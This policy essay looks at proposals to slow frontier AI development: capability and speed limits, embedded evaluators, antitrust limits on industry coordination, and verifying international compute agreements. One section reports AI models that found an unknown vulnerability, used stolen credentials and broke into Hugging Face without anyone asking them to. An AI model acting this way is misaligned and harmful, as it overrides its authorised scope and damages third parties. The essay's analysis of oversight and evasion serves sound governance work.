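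Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that any company can calculate on the same text. But small differences in it matter a great deal. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are only 0.08 apart, so a 5% error would be more than half of that gap. A company can also change its score without changing its model's ability. Lambert points out in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary size is enough to lower perplexity, so scores from models with different vocabularies are not comparable. Measuring per character instead of per token would mostly fix this. A harder problem is that Pachocki offers perplexity as a measure of pre-training, and much of the recent improvement in AI has come from later stages of training.

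Pachocki would use the measure to limit how capable models are, not how quickly they improve. The companies would promise not to go beyond an agreed level of capability until their monitoring and security had reached set milestones. One milestone might be a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI's capability may exceed that of humans, and raising the limit as safety improved.

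Amodei also wants capability thresholds with matching safety standards, but would add a limit on how soon companies can use a new model to build the next one, with both enforced by legislation. He and Pachocki disagree partly about where the danger begins. Amodei most wants to prevent recursive self-improvement with no human involvement. Pachocki thinks trouble could come earlier, if AI helps people discover much better pre-training algorithms, and that a burst of such discoveries could come as soon as 2027. If he is right, a threshold based on AI replacing the whole research staff could be reached too late.

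### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's proposal avoids much of the difficulty of measuring pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he listed speed limits among five principles for legislation. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During the wait, Anthropic can still use a new model for safety research once it has established that the model is safe.

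An inspector would need a calendar and a record of what each model was used for, but not an estimate of the pace of progress. The limit would also matter more as research became more automated. With a 90-day wait before each new model could help build its successor, there could be at most about four such steps a year, however fast the models worked. With a 14-day wait, there could be up to 26. The limit would not stop a company from making a larger improvement at each step.

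Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay automation. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer rule would cover every small improvement. In practice, a company could release a series of models and argue that none was "significantly" better than the last. Lifland thought waiting periods were promising but wanted longer ones.

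Amodei first raised the idea of a speed limit in September, as something the US and its adversaries might agree on. He considered it harder to achieve than a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses or an agreement to test models before release. He argued, in remarks quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" while potentially making AI much safer. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent.

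This is convincing if both sides obey the limit. Suppose the US is ahead by 12 months of progress at the old pace. If both countries move at four times that pace, China reaches the current American level in three months. If both slow to twice the old pace, it takes six, so the American lead in calendar time grows. But if the US slows to twice the old pace and China continues at four times, China gains two months' worth of progress every month and catches up in six months. The comparison with missiles is also weaker here, because a country that can already retaliate gains little from a few extra missiles, whereas a lead in AI research could be used to build a bigger lead.

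How much anyone gives up also depends on where the limit is set. Dean W. Ball, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Such a limit would not slow anybody down at first. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Ball alongside another commentator, who liked the idea of a speed limit but had "no idea" how to measure one.

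### Did the July breach meet OpenAI's condition for a pause?

OpenAI's pledge to pause at the "critical" threshold applies to cyberattacks as well as self-improvement, and the Hugging Face breach was an early test of it. Nolan reported in late July that several outside safety experts thought the breach might have crossed that threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had.

The wording is compatible with both views. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model is "critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. The models in July found a previously unknown vulnerability, used stolen credentials and broke into a real company, Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. That looks much like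 the second description. But one break-in is little evidence that the models could exploit flaws in "many" critical systems, and people can reasonably disagree about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and how novel the attack was.

On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, may have critical cyber capabilities. In response, it restricted Astra to higher-security research environments, as it disclosed a month later. Whether this satisfied the pledge depends on whether "may have" counts as reaching the threshold and whether tighter security counts as the better controls that would end a pause, both of which OpenAI decides.

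The restrictions also had a limited effect on the company's pace. In the week after they were imposed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work that OpenAI analysed, but researchers offset about 85% of that drop by moving computing power to other models. A trigger that restricts only the model that failed a test may therefore leave total training almost unchanged.

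## How could rival companies slow down together?

If only one company slows down when a trigger is met, that mostly changes who is in the lead. Rivals that want to slow down together must agree on what each will do and how to check that the others are doing it. American competition law also forbids many agreements between rivals to hold back. On 12 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publicly supported pacing, but they left most of these problems unresolved.

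### What the four leaders said

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. Eastern time. He argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training or technical progress. They would take long enough to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. An hour later Musk quoted the essay on X and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, replied at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but "the details need working through", according to Berkowitz.

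Amodei promised that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. ABC News reported that Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no specific promises. Musk's reply was more surprising because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. However, he wrote only three words of agreement, from which rivals can infer very little about what SpaceXAI will do.

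The leaders may also have had other reasons to speak up. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their support was a ploy for the election or for regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has less to lose from a slowdown that holds everyone in place, so its support is weaker evidence of concern than the same support from a company that is behind.

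### Amodei's plan for American companies

Amodei's plan has two domestic steps, followed by an attempt at international coordination. The first step is embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's, because someone would have to check that companies kept any later promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.

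Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The standards would tie each level of capability to matching safety requirements, such as evaluations, audits and interpretability testing (examining a model's internal workings). A standard slows a company only if the safety work takes longer than the capability work. A company that passes every test in two weeks can then move on, but if an agreed limit required a 60-day wait, it would have to wait another six and a half weeks. Limits therefore slow companies more reliably than standards do. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

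American companies could not slow down for long by themselves under this plan. Amodei wrote that if they slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He hoped pacing might give safety work "even an extra year or two". If AI Futures Project is right that the lead is four to eight months, an agreement among American companies alone could provide only part of that time.

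OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already privately discussing an industry-wide safety body to set common standards for the most powerful models, according to a report in The Information summarised in International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). The body might set checkpoints that developers would have to pass as their models improved. SpaceXAI was not among the companies named. The same three companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum with Microsoft in 2023 to share safety research and good practice, so a new body would add most if it could restrain its members, but that power would also make it legally risky.

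By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. The five principles in his second essay are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. He wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What an embedded evaluator can see

Outsiders have tested frontier models for years, but usually only the models that companies chose to show them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more access than companies had in the past. METR could test their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. But outsiders can't learn from a model's reasoning what the company is training next or where it is sending its computing power. When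 OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, researchers moved most of the lost compute elsewhere, and an outsider who could test only Astra would have missed the move.

An evaluator embedded in a company might catch it breaking its commitments. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR researchers employee-like access, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on alignment, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Amodei wants such evaluators to assess how models are trained, report incidents and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

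METR reports to the public. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, including information about compute and training.

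In November METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which covers much of what a rival would want to know about pace. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so rivals have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. In the spring pilot, where METR had shallower access, it had reported that redactions generally hid nothing important to its conclusions.

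METR has at least shown that it will disagree with the company hosting it. Anthropic's August risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from automated research were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If several companies had agreed to slow down at that threshold, they would have had to specify whose assessment counted.

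Even an imperfect evaluator could make a slowdown easier to sustain. In the assurance game described earlier, a company slows down only if it puts the chance that its rival is slowing above 0.8. Suppose it starts at 0.7, and an evaluator at the rival then issues a report. If the rival is really slowing, the evaluator finds no breach 95% of the time. If the rival is secretly racing, the evaluator catches it 60% of the time and finds nothing the other 40%. After a clean report, the chance that the rival is slowing is

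(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.85

That is enough for the company to slow down. If the evaluator caught only 30% of breaches, the figure would be 0.76, and the company would still race. With these numbers, the evaluator needs to catch a little under half of all breaches for the company to slow down.

Whether METR could do this is disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses such ties and works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable conflicts would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors answer to a government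 and the bank cannot remove them.

Anthropic partly answered this objection in its October terms by giving up the veto, and it says evaluators should not own shares in the companies they assess. It has also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, so it would not depend on METR alone. But an evaluator who can stay only while invited has some reason to avoid offending the company, and only a law giving evaluators a right to be there would fully solve this.

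AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety, because companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. This objection is stronger against shared safety standards than against speed limits, since an evaluator with good access could confirm that a company waited 60 days even if no one could say whether the model was safe by then.

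### Coordinated pausing, the 2023 version

Three years earlier, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* that developers pause together when one of their models fails a test for dangerous capabilities. That model's developer would pause some of its research and notify the others, which would pause related work even if their own models had passed. The developers would then study the danger, put safeguards in place, and resume only when they had met agreed safety thresholds.

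Suppose a company finds that its new model can give expert help with a biological weapon. If it reported the result honestly, its rivals would have to stop too, so it would lose less than if it stopped alone. A rival about to overtake it would lose more, and could be tempted to dispute the result or define "related work" very narrowly.

Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to run the scheme: public pressure alone, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor whose findings would bind all of them, and a legal requirement. They warned that antitrust law could be a serious obstacle.

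The 2026 plans depend less on a single warning sign. Embedded evaluators would be present all the time, and a speed limit would apply even to a company whose models had passed every test. These measures suit a danger that builds gradually, as the danger from automated research might. But the 2023 scheme was clearer about how companies should respond to an event like the Hugging Face breach. If the companies had adopted it and counted the breach as a failed test, OpenAI's rivals would have had to pause related work in July. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, which is a similar idea but leaves each company to decide what to do.

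### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits. But if competing oil companies agree to pump less oil, customers pay more, and courts will normally condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. An agreement among AI companies to improve their products more slowly looks uncomfortably like the oil agreement. Customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses.

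Antitrust enforcers have challenged agreements to delay technology before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the carmakers settled. That equipment would have protected the public, whereas AI companies would say they were delaying something dangerous, but this difference may help them less than one would expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court ruled that an association cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

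The risk depends on what the companies agree to do. No court has ruled on a pacing agreement, so the ratings below are a rough guide based on these general principles.

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone to slow down | Very low | There is no agreement |
| They jointly ask Congress for rules | Very low | The law protects appeals to government |
| They share safety research and incident reports | Low | Customers lose little, if prices and product plans stay out of it |
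| They adopt common safety tests | Low to moderate | Tests can improve products, but can also shut out or delay a rival |
| They agree to pause when one fails a test | High | They stop competing for a time, though for a specific safety reason |
| They agree on a speed limit or a cap on capability | High | The agreement directly restricts how fast products improve |

The most effective measures for pacing are near the bottom of the table. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted by itself, carries little antitrust risk, but his proposal for agreed limits on progress carries a lot. He therefore asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because a company can do most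 safety work alone, but a common limit requires agreement with its rivals.

A waiver might give the companies only limited protection. The Justice Department can tell them it doesn't intend to sue over a particular plan, but their customers could still sue. Broader protection generally has to come from Congress. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a legal defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government approves and supervises, but it was written for national defence and might not cover an AI slowdown.

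Regulators could also publish guidance on which kinds of cooperation they consider lawful. Guidance would probably be enough for companies to share safety research, but it would be a weak legal basis for a limit on development speed that delayed improvements for customers by months.

### The lawsuit over 12 September

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They argue that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow development, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. They say the coordination began to form with the employees' statement in July (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

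The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't dismiss the danger of AI either. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety.

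Antitrust plaintiffs' main difficulty will be showing that the companies agreed to slow down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough to sustain an antitrust complaint without facts that suggest an agreement. Four executives publicly endorsing an idea on the same day is suggestive, but no one can tell from "Dario is right" what Musk's company will do. Such vague endorsements give rivals little assurance, though the vagueness should help the companies in court. A private pact with dates and limits would be more useful for pacing development but much easier to challenge.

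The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. In cases like this, the parties usually spend the first months arguing over whether the judge should dismiss the suit, so the court may not address the legality of pacing for some time. Until it does, company lawyers have a reason to keep any talks general.

### A promise or a law?

On 3 September, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California, the lead sponsors of their states' AI safety laws, called on all frontier companies to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and third parties could verify it. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and that AI was likely to advance faster than governments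 could act. They did not see the framework as a replacement for government action.

The best argument for a voluntary agreement is that the companies could write one in weeks and revise it as they learned which measurements worked. But the framework the legislators asked for is close to what the subscribers say is illegal, and the legislators' letter cannot protect the companies from federal antitrust law. A state can sometimes shield such an agreement, but only if it adopts a clear policy favouring the agreement and actively supervises the companies.

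The White House also chose a voluntary approach, with less emphasis on pace. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on 29 September under which the companies would adopt internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies also pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The six companies were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk's AI company and the chip maker Nvidia. The pledge on external evaluation extends a version of Amodei's first step to Meta, which was not among the four companies that had endorsed his essay.

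A federal law could impose the same limit on every company operating in the US, including any that refused to sign an agreement. It would also remove most of the antitrust problem, because a company that waits 60 days to comply with a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. Congress could instead authorise the companies to agree on limits. That would protect them from antitrust lawsuits but leave each free to stay out, so it would help more in an assurance game, where each company prefers to slow down if the others do, than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by continuing whatever the others do.

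Sanders wants Congress to go much further and force a pause. Amodei's principles would require pacing without a pause, but they are an early outline for legislation, not a bill. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both conditions, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate". If Congress wrote those standards into law as a ceiling, states could find it harder to demand more.

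The administration was less keen on legislation. At the signing of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). However, the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. This would make the audits harder to abandon, but it would not slow any company down unless the government also limited the pace of development.

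## How could countries check that others had slowed down?

No American law could bind developers in China, so a slowdown that outlasted the American lead would work only if China slowed down too. Both governments would then want verification, a way to check that the other country was keeping its promise.

Embedded evaluators would be less useful between countries than between American companies. A government that wanted to cheat could order a company to mislead its evaluators, or build a data centre they didn't know about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that inspectors have to confirm both that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that nobody is using chips in undeclared ways, whether in a known data centre or a hidden one.

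### What a large training run needs

Chips are the natural place to start, because they are expensive and specialised, and a frontier model takes thousands of them to train. Suppose governments want to catch any training run of 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format. In a real run it might manage 40% of that, or about 4 × 10¹⁴, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. There are 7,776,000 seconds in 90 days, so a run of that length needs

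10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000 chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates that 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 32,000 would cost about $1 billion. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a site with 32,000 of them needs about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. Such a site is hard to hide because it needs a large grid connection or a private power plant, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect.

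A cheat willing to train for a full year could do the same run at a smaller site, with about 8,000 chips. Better algorithms would also reduce the number of chips needed. At the threefold yearly gain assumed earlier, about 3,600 chips could match the original run in the same 90 days after two years of progress, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

### Finding the chips and seeing what they do

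The table compares the main methods of verification.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How intrusive it is | Whether it exists today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | More chips than a country has declared | What the chips are doing | Fairly low: mostly sales and shipping records | Partly; nobody has a full register |
| Inspecting data centres | Undeclared chips and suspicious wiring at known sites | Hidden sites, and most software activity | High | Common in arms control, but not for AI |
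| Monitoring power and networks | Large training runs at known sites | Small experiments | Moderate for power, high for network traffic | Power meters do; secure network monitors need more work |
| Checking training records | False claims about how a developer trained a model | Runs left out of the records | High, since inspectors need code and data | Mostly in research |
| Chips that report their own use | Almost anything the chip runs | Older chips, and chips somebody has tampered with | High, unless the reports hide trade secrets | Basic security features do; reliable reporting does not |
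| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects of any kind, including hidden sites | Small, loyal or frightened teams | High for staff, low for equipment | Yes |

New chips are the easiest to count because a handful of factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all of them. To find chips already in use, MIRI proposes combining supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power data, intelligence and surprise inspections. AI Futures Project expects a search to find 98.5% of them. If a country owned the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the remaining 1.5% would be equivalent to 150,000 H100s, enough for four training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

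How much hidden chips matter depends on the agreement. Under Plan A, AI keeps advancing in the open, so a secret project would have to outpace a lawful effort that has far more chips. Under a ban, lawful development stops, so 150,000 hidden chips would be a serious threat. MIRI, which favours a ban, therefore cares more about the absolute number of unmonitored chips than about their share of the total.

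Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what it is being used for. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a much smaller group can answer a customer's question. Inspectors could tell the two apart with network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips. Power meters show how heavily the chips are being used but not for what, so inspectors would compare the readings with the work the owner had declared.

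An owner could cheat in that comparison by understating how efficiently its chips ran. Suppose a data centre's chips did 10²⁶ operations in three months, running at 40% of their top speed. The owner declares only 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations and says the chips ran at 30%. If inspectors cannot tell 30% from 40%, the owner has hidden a quarter of the compute. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a data centre could have run as an unsolved research problem.

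Inspectors could also check the record of a training run. The developer would save copies of the model as it trained, along with the code and data. Inspectors would pick stretches of the run at random, repeat them on a computer both countries trusted and see whether the results matched. Suppose the run has 10,000 stretches and the developer has faked 5% of them. By repeating 50, inspectors would have a 92% chance of finding at least one fake (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), using 0.5% of the original compute. But a developer might design code and data that pass the test, and inspectors couldn't repeat a run that the developer left out of the records.

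Chips that log traces of what they run could close many of these gaps. Inspectors would analyse the logs by methods that kept the model and data confidential. Many chips already have some of the necessary security features, such as secure boot, which stops a chip from starting up with unapproved software. But China would have good reason to worry about a hidden back door in an American chip, and governments might have to replace older chips. Someone might also be able to switch the chips off remotely, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. External devices are easier to trust because both countries can examine them before installation, and some would work with existing chips.

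Whistleblowers could expose violations that monitoring equipment misses. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. If only 20 know, it is 18%. In a country where whistleblowers fear prison, each person's chance of reporting might be 0.1%, and even a violation known to 200 people would have only an 18% chance of being reported. A whistleblower programme would need confidential ways to report, rewards, and protection from the state. That protection is hardest to provide in the countries where whistleblowers most need it.

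Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose combining six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that any one layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. Combining weaker versions would also help a lot. If three independent layers each had a 60% chance of detecting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one detected it. But the layers are not always independent. A hidden data centre could defeat both network taps and power meters, because inspectors can't install either in a building they don't know exists.

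The technology is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every obstacle they identified, but they expect countries to be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), because physical inspections can often substitute for technology that is not ready. So governments could verify a good deal today if they made the large concession of letting rivals inspect their data centres.

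### What inspectors would struggle to see

Small experiments are much harder to find than large runs. An experiment of 10²² operations is one ten-thousandth the size of the run above, and 16 H100s, which would fit in an ordinary server room, could finish it in 18 days. One such experiment matters little, but a company that runs thousands of them may discover algorithms that make its next large run far more effective. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else.

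A developer could also split a large training run between sites, which is known as distributed training. Eight sites with 4,000 chips each would draw less than 6 megawatts apiece and look much more like normal business data centres. Data moves more slowly between distant sites than inside one building, so the developer would lose some efficiency or need methods that use less communication. Inspectors could look for heavy traffic between the sites, but they would have to know which sites to watch.

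Automated research on existing chips may be the hardest activity to detect. A company could use thousands of AI agents to improve its algorithms in a data centre it had already declared. It would need no new buildings or chips, and its electricity use might not change. An inspector would see chips running an existing model, as they would if the company were serving customers. To tell the difference, the inspector would need records of what the model was doing, which would contain customers' data and the company's best ideas.

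With automation, fewer people would also need to know about a secret project. In the whistleblower example, replacing 180 of 200 researchers with AI cuts the chance of exposure from 87% to 18%. Verification therefore works best against large training runs and worst against automated research, the danger that most worries many supporters of pacing.

### A full draft treaty

The limits in MIRI's draft treaty against superintelligence are much stricter than the 10²⁶ operations in the example above.

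| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further | Banned |
| Training runs above 10²² operations but within these limits | Allowed only with prior approval and monitoring |
| Training runs below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Computing clusters more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only under monitoring |

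The ban would cover models that already look modest, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. MIRI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft allows exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But 20 such clusters working together could do it in 90 days, with about $10 million worth of chips. The draft forbids this because it counts chips that work together as a single cluster. Inspectors would still have to notice that 20 server rooms were cooperating.

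Before a training run above 10²² operations, the developer would have to hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing. They would check that it used only techniques from an approved list. They would not be allowed to take data or storage devices away. If the model began to show worrying abilities, a central technical body could order a pause.

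The US and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. This makes the draft more acceptable to both governments but could also weaken it. The council approves "challenge inspections", which let one country demand access to a suspicious site in another, and under the draft it generally acts by consensus. Taken literally, this rule would let either country block an inspection of itself. The other could still gather its own intelligence, and a refusal would look suspicious, but a refusal is weaker evidence than an inspector's report.

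Like Plan S, the draft would ban some research into better algorithms. MIRI cites an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. MIRI thinks this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. That argument gets weaker as AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

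Countries outside the agreement would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a country were caught working towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project in other ways, presumably including sabotage or force. The restrictions would end when AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous. MIRI's suggested conditions for this include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement among experts that the methods would work on superintelligence, and a cautious international project to build it. MIRI leaves the details open, so governments could argue for years about whether they had met the conditions.

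The institute acknowledges that its plan would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create powers that governments could abuse. It also says the political will for such a treaty does not exist and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

MIRI cites the precedent of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the US and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The treaty shows that rivals can agree on a numerical limit, but also that verification can take a long time to work out. The two countries argued for years about how to measure the size of each other's explosions, and the treaty came into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better methods.

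### Models that people have already downloaded

Inspectors cannot do much about models whose weights are already public. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can copy them to another computer and keep using them, even if their government later signs an agreement. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has about 671 billion weights, which take up roughly 671 gigabytes at one byte each. The whole model would fit in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave unmonitored.

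MIRI's draft would limit further training of such a model to 10²³ operations, which 16 H100s would take about six months to reach at the speed assumed above. People could still make the model more useful without training it, by giving it better instructions or software tools, and the draft does not count methods like prompting as restricted training techniques.

An agreement can slow the arrival of more capable public models, but it can't undo earlier releases. If governments act before anyone publishes a model that can do dangerous work on a few chips, they can concentrate on large training runs. After that, they also have to control how people use existing models, which would mean monitoring far more computers. MIRI makes the same argument for stopping before dangerous systems exist, whether or not anyone plans to publish them.

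### Amodei's ladder of agreements

Amodei thinks democracies should try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, and he wrote that a deal would have to take seriously how hard verification is. ABC News reported that his September essay describes several levels of agreement, starting with the most feasible.

1. Countries ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons or helping users to do so.
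2. They test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, possibly through a global standards body.
3. They set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

The first step is easiest partly because no government wants terrorists to have biological weapons. Each country could also check the other's public models by testing whether they help with dangerous requests. Neither could see what the other's military was doing with a private model, so the ban would be more convincing for products than for secret weapons programmes.

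Testing before release requires more access, because inspectors would need to know that the model they tested was the one the company went on to sell, not a safer version prepared for the test. A speed limit would slow AI the most, but it would also require the most access and be the hardest to check, because inspectors would have to follow what companies did with their models internally.

In November Amodei said his international aim was coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment. The controls could help preserve the American lead, but they also encourage smuggling, and owners of smuggled chips have a strong reason to hide them from inspectors later.

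### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither has agreed to slow down. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House statement called the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, while the otherwise similar Chinese statement called it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither side explained which incidents should trigger a warning or what it would have to contain, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

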